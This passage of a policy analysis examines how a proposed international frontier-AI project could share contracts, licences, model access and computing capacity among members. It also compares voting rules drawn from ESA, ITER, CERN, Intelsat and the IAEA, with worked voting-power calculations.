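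Progress on revising ESA's geographic return rules has been slow. France pressed for a revision at the ministers' meeting in November 2025, according to ISS Tracker's *Diverging priorities shape opening day of ESA Ministerial 2025*. France has a large, integrated rocket industry and would probably gain from open competition. Smaller members have more to lose, and *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, by the industry's trade association, Eurospace, describes the balance between their interests and faster procurement as delicate. In December 2025, ESA's head, Aschbacher, wrote about the update as still to come. ESA (2026) listed no change to geographic return among the key outcomes of its October council meeting.

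An AI project would have much less work to share among its members. In Juijn and colleagues' €31.5 billion budget, chips and the connections between them cost €18 billion, most of which would probably go to American suppliers. The remaining €13.5 billion covers buildings, power equipment, energy, staff and everything else. A member paying 10% of the budget would contribute €3.15 billion and could expect at most about €1.35 billion back, even counting its citizens' salaries. Its return coefficient could still be 1, because the formula leaves out contracts with firms outside the membership.

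The Centre for Future Generations has another reason to avoid proportional return, a rule that ties the funding each country receives to what it pays. It worries that governments with much influence over programme funding would favour projects that help their own industries. Its design would still spread some of the money, because the project would fund universities and companies across Europe to do the less sensitive research, while the sensitive work would stay in-house at a central site. A country could therefore benefit without a quota, but nothing would tie the funding to its contribution.

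### Parts and inventions at ITER

ITER gets a similar result to ESA without calculating a ratio. Under the agreement in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), each member normally contributes through its own "domestic agency". The agency orders the parts that the member has promised, so much of the money can stay in the country. ITER's council may move a part from one member to another only if the members concerned agree, so a member can keep its work even when someone else could do it better.

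Members also want to learn how to build a fusion reactor, and for this the agreement relies on licences. Article 10 commits the members to spreading the project's knowledge as widely as is appropriate, on equal terms for all of them. An annex on intellectual property sets out how:

- A member, agency or supplier that invents something while working on ITER may own the invention. It must let the other members use it free of charge in publicly funded fusion research.
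- For commercial fusion power, the owner must offer the other members a licence on terms at least as good as any outsider gets. It can charge for this licence.
- Outside fusion, the agreement only encourages owners to make deals.
- The ITER organisation owns what its own staff invent and licenses it to the members on similar terms. Any royalties go into its budget.

Suppliers keep ownership of inventions they already had. If the reactor needs one of these inventions, the other members get a free licence to use it for research. Trade secrets have more protection. The organisation may use a supplier's secrets to build, run and repair the reactor but must keep them confidential. Members that want them for their own research have to negotiate and pay.

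The EU pays 45% of ITER's construction costs and India 9%, yet both have the same rights to the results. This seems sensible because one member can use knowledge without leaving less for the others. It also avoids disputes over what share of an invention a 9% contribution should earn.

The ITER rules would be harder to apply to AI. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier AI companies rely mostly on trade secrets and rarely on patents. A patent is public, and its owner can sue a company that uses the invention without permission, but a trade secret is more likely to leak with each member that receives it. For training methods and model weights, ITER's rules for suppliers' secrets are therefore a better starting point than its rules for inventions. The project could use the secrets for its own work, and members would get the model's services without necessarily getting the weights.

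The ITER agreement does not require members to transfer technology if doing so would break their own export control laws. This is a reasonable precaution for magnets, but an AI treaty should not copy the clause unchanged either. A government with the weights on its territory could add them to its export control list and then lawfully refuse to share them.

### Publication and dangerous models

CERN has the simplest rule. Its convention requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Member states may withhold their own information if they think sharing it would harm their security, but this exception doesn't cover the results of CERN's own work.

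An AI project would need almost the opposite of CERN's arrangement, since its results would be dangerous. Publishing the weights would also weaken the reason for joining, because a country that paid nothing could download the model and run it on its own chips, just like a member that had paid billions. CERN's members accept that non-members can use its results because reading a physics paper doesn't give anyone much of an advantage over them.

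The Centre for Future Generations proposes to relax the duty to publish in three stages, as models become more capable:

1. At first, the project would publish its models openly, so that small firms could build on them.
2. When open release became too risky, the project would give the weights only to approved companies, which would help to fund its programmes in return.
3. Models with extreme security risks would stay inside the project, and customers would send their requests to it.

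This is a good order, but a project that reaches the frontier might never use the first stage for its main model. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues noted that the most advanced closed models had reportedly passed the thresholds at which their developers strongly protect the weights. A joint project's first frontier model would probably start in the second or third stage. The project would then release only smaller models openly, and perhaps old ones once equally capable models were freely available elsewhere. Open release also can't be reversed, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. So if the project is unsure about a model's risks, it should start with the more restrictive stage.

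A joint AI project could keep much of CERN's publication practice, except for the weights and the most sensitive methods. The Centre wants the project to publish safety assessments and disclose what its models can do, including models still in training. The project could also publish methods for making models reliable, though some of these would help rivals build better products. Test results need more care, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack is partly a set of instructions. The project could publish the conclusion and share the details only with members' security agencies. Members would still benefit from publication, but it would no longer be the main thing they get for their money.

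### Profit, licences and tiers in the AI proposals

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes paying members profits in proportion to their investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23% in stages. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning mainly those that don't train frontier models without permission. Half would be split equally among these countries and half by population.

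Suppose the project makes $100 billion in annual profit, and 190 countries with 8 billion people qualify. Each country would get about $26 million plus 63 cents per inhabitant. A country of one million people would receive about $27 per person, and a country of 1.4 billion about 64 cents. The payment is a small reward for giving up a technology that might transform the economy, though it would grow with the profits. Countries in good standing would also get access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. For a large country, these benefits are probably worth more than the dividend.

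The reserved equity seems intended to be free, in which case the other shareholders would have to pay for it. If all the other equity were sold, the United States would provide 52/90 of the money, about 58%, and receive 52% of the profit. The project would own the models and other intellectual property. Members would also be allowed to buy frontier chips, an unusual benefit because most of them can currently buy chips without joining.

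Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that would give its members' firms guaranteed, cheap use of the models and would not have to seek short-term returns for shareholders. In some cases all members would share the licensing rights, and in others the rights would depend on how much money, computing power, data or talent each member had contributed. Their blueprint cites CERN's proportional contributions as a model for this, but CERN scales only what members pay, not what they receive. The blueprint leaves the founders to choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

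In the Centre for Future Generations' design, access depends mainly on trust. Full members, which pay substantially more, could use models from the upper security tier. Partial members would get cloud-based products and non-sensitive research. A company from a full member could still lose access because of its ties to an untrusted government. Any profit would come later, if the project sold access to its most capable models. Joint Undertakings, the legal form the Centre prefers, often reinvest their surplus, but their governing boards can approve payments to members.

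Tiers based on trust are easier to defend than tiers based on money, because the risk to the model weights depends on a member's security rather than its dues. But if full membership also costs more, a trusted country that can't afford the higher dues gets the weaker models.

### A member that pays 5% and uses 15%

Dues based on national income can produce a large mismatch with use. Consider a member with a large population and a modest income. It pays 5% of the project's costs, and its economy needs 15% of the computing power that the members use to run the model. Suppose development costs €10.5 billion a year, as in the Centre's estimate, and running the model for all members costs another €6 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration. The member's yearly payments, in millions of euros, depend on the rule:

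| Rule | Development | Running | Total | Share of running capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members pool both costs, with unlimited use | 525 | 300 | 825 | 15% |
| Members pool both costs, with use limited to share of dues | 525 | 300 | 825 | 5% |
| Dues cover development, and users pay for running | 525 | 900 | 1,425 | 15% |
| Users pay for both | 1,575 | 900 | 2,475 | 15% |
| Project sells access at 50% above cost and shares profit by investment | 525 | 1,200 | 1,725 | 15% |

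If use is unlimited, the other members subsidise the heavy user by €600 million a year, and nobody has much reason to save computing power. Limiting the heavy user to its share of dues leaves two-thirds of its needs unmet. Strictly scaling access to contributions would have roughly this effect, which looks wasteful. The extra use would cost the other members nothing if the heavy user paid for the chips and electricity.

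Charging by use for everything triples the member's bill compared with pooling, so the member might prefer to buy an American model. In the last row, the member pays €1,350 million for access and gets €150 million back as 5% of the profit. The heavy user in effect pays €300 million a year to members that invested more than they use. This transfer is defensible because the investors took the risk that the model would fail, and it recovers part of the development cost from users without the need to forecast use.

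The third rule seems the best of the five for a project that isn't meant to make a profit. Its weakness is that a member might pay as little as possible towards development, since it gets the full model anyway. Compulsory dues on a fixed scale mostly solve this. Where contributions are voluntary, giving more access to members that pay more makes more sense, because governments need a reason to pay.

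The blueprint mostly leaves out the capacity to run the models, which is much harder to divide when chips are scarce. Suppose every member's needs grow by a fifth while capacity stays the same. This member, which pays 5% of the dues, now needs 18% of capacity, and the others together need 102%. If the project allocates capacity by dues, the member gets about 28% of what it needs and the others get about 93%. If the project cuts everyone's use by the same percentage, every member gets about 83% of what it needs. Big contributors will argue for allocation by dues, and heavy users will argue for equal percentage cuts.

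If the project runs short of computing capacity, a member that holds the model weights can build its own data centres, but a member that can only send requests to the project can't. The project is also most likely to withhold the weights of its most capable models. A guaranteed minimum supply in the treaty should therefore matter more to a heavy user than a small reduction in its dues. For example, the treaty could provide that no member's supply falls below two-thirds of its needs while others receive a larger share of theirs.

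## Equal votes or votes in proportion to payment

A member that uses the model heavily but pays little may not have enough votes to defend its supply of computing power. Its number of votes depends on the rule the founders choose. CERN gives each member state one vote, ITER weights votes by contribution, and Intelsat weighted them by use of its satellites. The IAEA gives every state on its governing board one vote, but reserves some of the seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. In the kind of company Bostrom proposes, votes would come with shares, and some shares would carry far more votes than others.

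### Members, contributions, seats and shares

Article V of CERN's convention gives each member state one vote in the council. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and the budget needs two-thirds. Germany and Estonia, the largest and smallest payers, have one vote each. If all 25 members voted, the 17 smallest payers could pass a budget against the other eight while paying less than 30% of it.

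Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that outside observers pushed CERN to adopt weighted votes and that the choice of equal votes was controversial. The source is a rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models, so its details need some caution. CERN's council tries to reach consensus, which probably helps explain why the large contributors have tolerated equal votes for so long.

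ITER weights members' votes by their contributions. The EU has about 45% of the votes and the other six members about 9% each, so the EU needs at least one partner for a simple majority. But many of the biggest decisions must be unanimous. According to Forethought, these include the budget, the choice of Director-General and the adoption of the weighted voting system itself. India can therefore block the budget, as the EU can, though it pays a fifth as much towards construction.

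The IAEA has roughly 180 member states, each with one vote in its General Conference. A 35-member Board of Governors does much of the agency's work, including deciding whether to report a cheating state to the UN Security Council. Thirteen of its seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. Every board member has one vote, so the advantage of those thirteen countries is the seat itself, and it is a large one because more than 160 countries compete for the rest. The thirteen could also block a budget by voting together, because it needs a two-thirds majority of the board.

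An AI project could reserve seats to keep its board small and ensure that members with expertise are always on it. But it would need a clear measure of which countries are "advanced", and the list might change within a year or two. Computing capacity is probably the easiest measure to check, but it would favour countries that host data centres for foreign companies.

Bostrom's company would partly separate votes from profit. In his example, all shares take part in the profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A. The company could restrict the other two classes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give Class C to its founders and other key parties. Suppose that it issues a billion shares with equal rights to profit:

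| Class | Votes per share | Shares (million) | Share of profit | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 900 | 90% | 31.1% |
| B | 10 | 99 | 9.9% | 34.3% |
| C | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 34.6% |

Class C holders would receive a thousandth of the profit but have over a third of the votes. Bostrom would ideally like both to be widely held, but the scheme would also suit a government that wants to raise money from others without giving up control. He also suggests that the company might limit any one foreign country to, say, 20%. The limit would have to apply to votes as well as shares, because in the example a country that bought all of Classes B and C and another 100 million Class A shares would own exactly 20% of the company but have 72% of the votes.

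### Intelsat's votes by use

Intelsat is the main precedent for allocating votes by use, and it is also an example of a leading power agreeing to limit its own vote. It grew out of an American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 provided for the company and required it to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. The company's own history, COMSAT (1978), dates its formation as a private corporation to 1 February 1963. Telecommunications carriers received half of its shares and the general public received the other half. The US President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

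Intelsat's interim agreement took effect on 20 August 1964, according to HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). A committee of members governed the system, and COMSAT, a private company, managed it. COMSAT also cast the American votes, which were a majority on the committee.

There was no satellite traffic to count yet, so the negotiators estimated each country's use from its international telephone calls. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the American share at 60.1%. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. This cap is supposed to have kept the American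 share at 50.5% or more, but 83% of 60.1% is only 49.9%, so the starting share was probably closer to 61%. The cap was clearly meant to preserve the American majority however many countries joined.

That majority was enough for procedural matters. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the budget, charges, contracts and launches, needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed support from at least some Europeans. If the committee disagreed after 60 days, the extra share required fell to 8.5% for decisions on the type of satellite system, the budget, contracts and launches.

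Suppose COMSAT wanted a particular satellite and every European government opposed it. With the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, COMSAT would lose at first but win two months later. If Japan sided with the Europeans, COMSAT would need votes from Europe or from later members. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision but could not block it permanently by themselves. Canada, Australia and Japan had more influence than their combined 8.5% share would normally give them, although it would have weakened as others joined. If newcomers had taken their full 17%, the three countries' share would have fallen to about 7.1%, no longer enough for COMSAT to win with their support alone, even after 60 days.

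The committee settled most matters without a formal vote, but the shares still mattered because everyone could work out who would win a vote.

The interim agreement also required the United States to convene talks on a permanent settlement. The talks began in February 1969 and took more than two years, and the final text built on a compromise that Japan and Australia had proposed. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979.

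A new Board of Governors could now decide important matters either with two-thirds of the weighted votes or with the support of all but three of its members, whatever their weight. To reach two-thirds, the United States needed almost 27 percentage points of other members' votes, compared with 12.5 or 8.5 before. It could still block a two-thirds majority alone, but the rest of the board could overrule it unless at least three other governors sided with it. Treaty changes went to an assembly in which each government had one vote, and needed the support of either two-thirds of the states, holding two-thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states.

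Washington was far enough ahead to build the system alone, and investors had put $200 million into COMSAT before the interim agreement existed. Forethought gives several reasons why it still chose to share control:

- **Prestige.** Two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked aides how to win the space race. A global satellite system was one of the proposals he accepted. It was meant to win over developing countries, and a system that the US imposed on them would have made poor propaganda.
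- **The alternative at home.** The telephone company AT&T planned its own network, which officials expected to serve mainly rich countries. A joint system run by COMSAT was partly a way to stop this.
- **Practical needs.** Other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them. An international body in which each country had one vote also assigned the radio frequencies.
- **Timing.** American officials expected their lead to shrink, so they gave up some later influence in exchange for control over the first decisions, such as the choice of satellite.

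The last reason may be the hardest to reproduce with AI. Forethought notes that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs Taiwan's chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. But it adds that a country that expects its lead to grow has less reason to trade away later influence. A lead might well grow if AI systems speed up AI research. Washington's decision in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to the most advanced American models also suggests that it now puts control ahead of goodwill, at least when it acts in a hurry.

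Measuring use to allocate votes would also be awkward. Intelsat's members could measure telephone traffic, and they still chose a formula that suited the largest member. An AI project would have to decide whether requests from a German firm's office in Canada count as German or Canadian. Members could also run the model on pointless tasks to earn votes. Charging for use would limit this, but a rich government might think the extra votes were worth the money.

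### Should members that pay more decide more?

O'Neill and Peleg (2000) describe a recurring quarrel over the voting rules of international organisations. Rich states want more power because they pay more, and poor states insist on the equality of sovereign states. The rich states' argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Members that pay more lose more money when the project fails or wastes it.
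2. Those who stand to lose more from a decision should have more influence over it.
3. A member's payments are a fair measure of what it stands to lose.
4. So votes should be in proportion to payments.

The first step is true if stakes are measured in euros, but less clearly true if they are measured by sacrifice. If dues follow national income, every member gives up the same fraction of its income, and a failure hurts them all about equally. A cap on the largest payer's share worsens the mismatch between votes and sacrifice. In the five-member project with a 25% cap, the smallest member pays about 2.3 times as large a share of its income as the largest, but would have fewer than half as many votes. Supporters can reply that the project needs euros rather than sacrifice, and that a government with billions at stake will watch the spending more carefully. This seems right for budgets, contracts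 and schedules.

The third step is the weakest for AI, because a country's exposure to a cyberattack has little to do with its dues. The host country also takes on risks that its dues don't reflect, such as sabotage of the data centres.

Weighted votes also make disputes over the value of contributions more important. If the treaty credits chips delivered late at their original price, the member that delivered them gets too many votes as well as too much credit. Weights can also be hard to change. At the IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, votes depend on quotas, and any change to the quotas needs 85% of the votes. The United States can block a change by itself, and Forethought cites the view that it now has too many votes and China too few. An AI project would do better to recalculate votes automatically, as CERN does with its dues.

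Many negotiators probably care more about the blunter argument that large payers won't join unless they get more votes. The clearest example is the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor. Its members would not accept weighted votes, and the United States stayed out. Small payers seem much less bothered by having few votes. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom both joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they have around 1% and 3% of the votes. But the bank makes loans, and governments may mind being outvoted on loans less than on the release of a powerful AI model.

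Germany, however, has stayed in CERN with one vote, and Western powers joined the GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, even though every member had an equal vote. Forethought attributes the GATT case to its being mostly a place to negotiate, which members could easily leave. An easy exit is therefore a partial substitute for votes in a trade forum, but a member that leaves an AI project may lose access to the model and have to leave its money and chips behind.

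### Should everyone affected have a say?

The other argument starts from harm instead of money:

1. The use of a frontier model can do serious harm in countries that paid little or nothing towards it.
2. A state should have a say in decisions that could seriously harm its people, whatever it pays.
3. Only a vote gives a state a reliable say, because the others can ignore advice.
4. So affected states should have votes that do not depend on payment.

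The first step is hard to dispute for the most capable models. The second is appealing, but it seems to require votes for about 190 states, because nearly every country could suffer from a cyberattack or a pandemic that a model made easier. Bostrom objects to projects on that scale because powerful governments and investors would have little reason to support them, and because it would be hard to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

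The second step also does not lead to equal votes. O'Neill and Peleg note that a decision affects more people in a larger country. By that reasoning, a country of a billion people would deserve more votes than one of a million. Giving each state one vote follows instead from the idea that states are legally equal, which needs its own defence. Votes by population would make India the largest voter in almost any project it joined, and the main payers would be unlikely to accept this.

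Non-paying states would also lose little from delay. A state that has paid nothing and expects no profit might vote against every release, or trade its vote for free access. A limited vote therefore seems better than a general one. Affected states could vote on whether to release a dangerous model, but only paying members could vote on the budget.

The third step also has exceptions. A state could have a right to see test results, to demand a delay or to claim compensation, each of which could bind the project without a vote. Representation is another option. The 22 elected governors at the IAEA cannot speak for every country, but they make it much harder for the other 13 to run the board in their own interest. The Seabed Authority went further and divided its council into four chambers, for the main consumers of minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, the exporters and the developing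 countries. An important decision needs two-thirds of the whole council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. This protects all four groups, but so many vetoes would be unworkable for a project that had to decide quickly whether to withdraw a dangerous model.

Bostrom answers the concern about excluded countries differently. He points out that a project owned by the American government alone would shut out 95.8% of the world's population, while anyone with savings could buy shares in the company he proposes. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. A nationalised American project would score about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes, while worldwide share ownership would probably score between 0.90 and 0.92.

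This is a fair argument against nationalisation but a weak one for shareholder votes, because both numbers are close to the maximum. The richest 1% own almost half of global wealth. Bostrom accepts that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. Buying a meaningful number of votes would take a lot of money.

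### What voting rules cost

The two arguments are about fairness. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, instead take an economic approach. They weigh decision costs, the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision, against exploitation costs, the losses a winning majority can impose on the members it outvotes. A higher voting threshold raises decision costs because more members must agree, and lowers exploitation costs because fewer members can be outvoted.

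Suppose six members vote on releasing a model. Five would gain €1 billion each, and the sixth would lose €10 billion to cyberattacks. A majority would release the model at a net loss of €5 billion, while a unanimity rule would let the sixth member stop it. Now suppose the five would gain €10 billion each and the sixth would lose €1 billion. Release would bring a net gain of €49 billion, but under unanimity the sixth member could block it or demand a large payment for its consent. Neither rule works in both cases. Weighting votes by payment doesn't solve this either, because it only makes it less likely that a member that pays a large share is the one that loses.

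The difficulty arises because ordinary voting gives members equal votes or votes in proportion to payment, however much a decision matters to each of them. Posner and Weyl (2015) make the same complaint about majority rule in democracies in *Voting Squared*. Posner and Sykes think that quadratic voting could solve this problem in theory. Voters buy votes on each question, and the price is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, voters buy votes roughly in proportion to how much they care. In the first example, the sixth member would buy ten votes for every one that each of the others bought, and the release would fail by 10 to 5. In the second, it would pass by 50 to 1.

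Posner and Sykes admit that the system may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon. It is also particularly vulnerable to collusion among governments. Ten votes cost one government 100 units, but two friendly governments can buy five each for a total of 50, so a coalition could get more votes than its members' interest in the question justifies. The system is still useful for testing whether other rules give members more influence when they have more at stake. Payment is a good measure of a member's stake in a budget decision but a poor one when the decision concerns a cyberattack.

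### What founders have chosen

Equal votes are more common than weighted ones. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) covers the original voting rules of 266 organisations that governments founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% required unanimity and 20% had weighted votes. The figures cover only each organisation's main decision-making body and its rule for ordinary business, so they leave out combinations of rules like ITER's. Weighted votes became rarer in new organisations from the late 1970s.

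The kind of organisation makes a large difference to how votes are allocated. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, being a bank or investment fund raises the probability of weighted votes by 76 percentage points, regulating a commodity raises it by 30, and having a major power among the founders raises it by about 8. Being a security organisation raises the probability of unanimity by 48 points. The predicted chance of unanimity also falls as the number of founders grows, from roughly 50% with about five founders to 25% with fifteen and close to zero with more than forty.

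A joint AI project would resemble several of these. It would be small and concerned with security, which favors unanimity, but like a bank it would depend on a few large contributors, which favors weighted votes. ITER's combination of the two looks like a natural result of these pressures. However, the statistics show only which rules founders agreed to, and a rule that gets governments to sign may still work badly afterwards.

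There is less evidence on how well the rules work. Blake and Payton argue that members are more likely to follow decisions taken unanimously, since a government that objects can veto them. Members are least likely to comply under weighted voting, because a small member that often loses has little reason to. This is a serious problem if the small member hosts some of the project's data centres.

Requiring unanimity may also make organisations less effective. Forethought summarises a 2022 survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, in which about 1,000 delegates from around 50 organisations rated their own organisation. Delegates rated organisations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems, and gave better ratings to regional organisations and those with independent secretariats. The ratings are opinions rather than measures of results, and the causation could run the other way, since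 governments may insist on consensus for the problems that are hardest to solve. But the finding fits what Posner and Sykes would expect, and the delegates had first-hand experience of the organisations they rated.

Voting rules may matter less than what members want from the organisation. Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, used the first quantitative data set on the performance of international organisations. He concluded that the main obstacle to good performance was governments using the organisations for narrow national interests, rather than officials ignoring governments' instructions. This is some reason to worry about both voting systems, because a dominant payer can use a weighted majority to steer contracts to its own firms, and a group of small members can do the same with equal votes.

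### Partly weighted votes in a CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations names its proposal after CERN but uses a different voting rule. Each full member would have a representative on a governing board, and its number of votes would depend partly on its investment, including in the supermajority votes for major decisions. The Centre compares its design to the European Investment Bank and the EU's supercomputing undertaking, which use similar rules for some decisions. The proposed voting rule therefore falls somewhere between CERN's and ITER's.

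The effect of weighting votes partly by payment depends on what share of the votes is split equally. The IMF splits about 5% equally among its members and distributes the rest by quota. An AI project could instead split half equally. The table shows how much this choice would matter in the five-member project without a cap, where payments follow income. The usage figures are invented.

| Member | Equal votes | By payment | By use | 5% equal, rest by payment | Half equal, half by payment |
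|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 32% | 39% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 20% | 24.75% | 22.5% |
| C | 20% | 15% | 15% | 15.25% | 17.5% |
| D | 20% | 12% | 15% | 12.4% | 16% |
| E | 20% | 8% | 18% | 8.6% | 14% |

With the IMF's formula, E has hardly more votes than it would get by payment alone. Splitting half the votes equally gives E 14%, but A and B together still have 52.5%, enough for a simple majority on their own. The founders would have to split a larger part equally, or require more than a simple majority, to give the three smaller members any say in a dispute with the two largest.

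The Centre's plan also leaves open who would cast the votes for the EU's own money. It suggests only a possible tie-breaking seat for the European Commission. Ties are rare when votes are weighted, though common when they are equal, so this seat might hardly ever matter.

Suppose the EU budget pays 30% of the costs and national governments pay the rest. If only national payments counted, the UK, Switzerland and Canada would have a larger share of the votes than of the total cost, because none of their money comes through the EU budget. If the Commission voted with the full 30%, it could be the largest member of the board. The simplest solution is probably to credit each EU country with its share of the EU money. Germany and France would then have more votes, and the Commission would have none.

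## Voting weight, thresholds and real voting power

From 1958 to 1973, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, and that vote could never change a result. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a decision needed 12. Luxembourg's vote would have mattered only if the votes in favour from other members totalled exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, credit a 1976 paper by Brams and Affuso with probably the first demonstration of this.

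The five-member AI project with votes in proportion to payment has the same defect if a simple majority decides. A has 40% of the votes, B 25%, C 15%, D 12% and E 8%. A and E together have only 48%. A has a majority with any one of B, C or D, and B, C and D together have 52%, so none of these groups needs E. E would therefore pay €840 million a year for a vote that never affects the result, and this isn't apparent from the list of votes alone.

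### The thresholds at CERN and ITER

CERN's members all have one vote, so its thresholds do most of the work. In its council's rules of procedure, CERN (2023) lists the majority that each kind of decision needs:

| Threshold | Votes needed if all 25 members vote | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of members voting | 13 | Everything without a rule of its own |
| Two-thirds of members voting | 17 | The budget |
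| Two-thirds of all members | 17 | New programmes, the scale of contributions, the Director-General, expelling a member |
| Unanimity of all members | 25 | New members, changes to the convention |

The two middle thresholds differ when members abstain, although they look identical. Suppose nine members vote yes, four vote no and twelve abstain. A budget passes, because nine is more than two-thirds of the thirteen who voted. A new scale of contributions fails by eight votes. An abstention is therefore neutral on the budget but works as a no on the scale, which matters to a government that would rather not take sides in public.

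CERN's council can also decide by consensus, and does so when it admits associate members. Consensus means that nobody objects and nobody calls a vote. It is a little weaker than unanimity, because a member that dislikes a proposal but stays silent does not block it.

CERN's convention requires only a simple majority for any question it does not single out. This is harmless in a physics laboratory, but an AI project would probably face important decisions every year that its founders had not foreseen, and under CERN's rule a simple majority could decide all of them. A higher default threshold seems safer, with a list of routine matters that a simple majority can settle.

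ITER's default rule is somewhat more cautious. Article 6 of its agreement, which the European Commission published in 2006, lists 26 powers of the council, 12 of which need unanimity. These 12 include the total budget, changes to cost-sharing, the appointment of the Director-General, new members and loans. The members must first try to reach consensus on everything else, and vote only if that fails.

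The annual budget belongs to this second group. India can block an increase in the total budget, but it can't by itself block a year's spending within the agreed total. An AI project could sensibly copy this division almost unchanged. A single member could then refuse to pay for a much larger training run than it had agreed to, but could not stop salaries to win some other argument.

In ITER, the EU, as host, can veto decisions that involve the host country's rules for safety, licensing and the environment.

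The ITER council normally meets twice a year. Under its draft rules of procedure, the chair can circulate a proposal between meetings, and it passes within about 30 days if no member objects. Where the agreement requires unanimity, every member must consent in writing. A month is fast for a magnet contract, but a joint AI project would need to act much sooner if someone were misusing a model.

### Counting the votes that matter

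The usual way to measure voting power, meaning how often a member's vote decides the outcome, is the Banzhaf index. It takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf, though the British scientist Lionel Penrose had worked out the idea earlier. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, applies it to the IMF. To calculate the index:

1. List every possible group of members that could vote yes.
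2. For each group that wins, find the members it could not win without. Each of them has a "swing" in that group.
3. Divide each member's swings by the total number of swings of all members.

Suppose ITER's votes followed its construction costs, so that the EU had five votes and the other six members one each. If a proposal needs six of the 11 votes to pass, the EU needs one ally. The other six members can split into yes and no in 64 ways, and the EU's vote decides the outcome in 62 of them. The exceptions are when all six vote no, so the proposal fails even with the EU's support, and when all six vote yes, so it passes without the EU. India's vote decides the outcome in only two cases, when it is the EU's only ally and when all six vote yes against the EU. The same is true of the other five members, so the total number of deciding votes is 62 + 6 × 2 = 74. The EU has 62/74 of the voting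 power, or 84%, and each other member has under 3%.

With a threshold of eight votes, the EU needs at least three allies. It can get them in 42 ways, so it has 42 swings. India now has a swing whenever it is the third ally, which can happen in 10 ways. The total is 102 swings, so the EU has 41% of the power and each other member about 10%. The table gives the same calculation for every threshold from six upwards. Its last column shows how many of the 128 possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a proposal.

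| Votes needed, out of 11 | EU's power | Each other member's power | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84% | 2.7% | 50% |
| 7 | 66% | 5.7% | 45% |
| 8 | 41% | 9.8% | 33% |
| 9 | 27% | 12.2% | 17% |
| 10 | 19% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 11 | 14% | 14.3% | 1% |

These percentages are calculated from the cost shares; neither ITER nor the Commission has published them. The EU's power ranges from 84% to 14%, even though the weights are the same in every row. A threshold of eight votes out of 11 comes closest to matching voting power to cost shares, but a proposal then passes in only a third of the combinations.

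A real weakness of the index is that it treats all combinations as equally likely. Governments have friends and rivals, and power indices leave these ties out, as Kovács and colleagues acknowledge. Another common measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, assumes that members join a coalition in random order and measures how often each member's arrival makes it win. By that measure, the EU would have 71% of the power with a threshold of six votes and 57% with a threshold of eight. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but by both indices the EU's power is well above its 45% of the votes at a threshold of six and falls as the threshold rises.

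The two indices can disagree much more than this. In an example by Petróczy, one member has 20% of the votes, 200 small members share the rest equally, and half of the votes are enough to win. The large member has 98% of the power by the Banzhaf index and 25% by the Shapley-Shubik index. If the small members vote independently, their votes nearly cancel out and the large member almost always decides the outcome, but this is no longer true if they organise into a bloc. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for the IMF, citing evidence that the Shapley-Shubik index understates the largest member's influence in bodies with a similar distribution of votes.

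### ITER's actual votes

ITER's votes do not seem to follow its costs so closely. Forethought assumed that vote shares matched cost shares, but could not find the council's rules of procedure, which set the votes. The adopted rules do not appear to be public, and ITER's *Governance* page describes what the council decides but does not give the votes. However, the European Commission attached a draft of the rules to its 2006 proposal. The draft gives one set of votes for building the reactor and another for running it.

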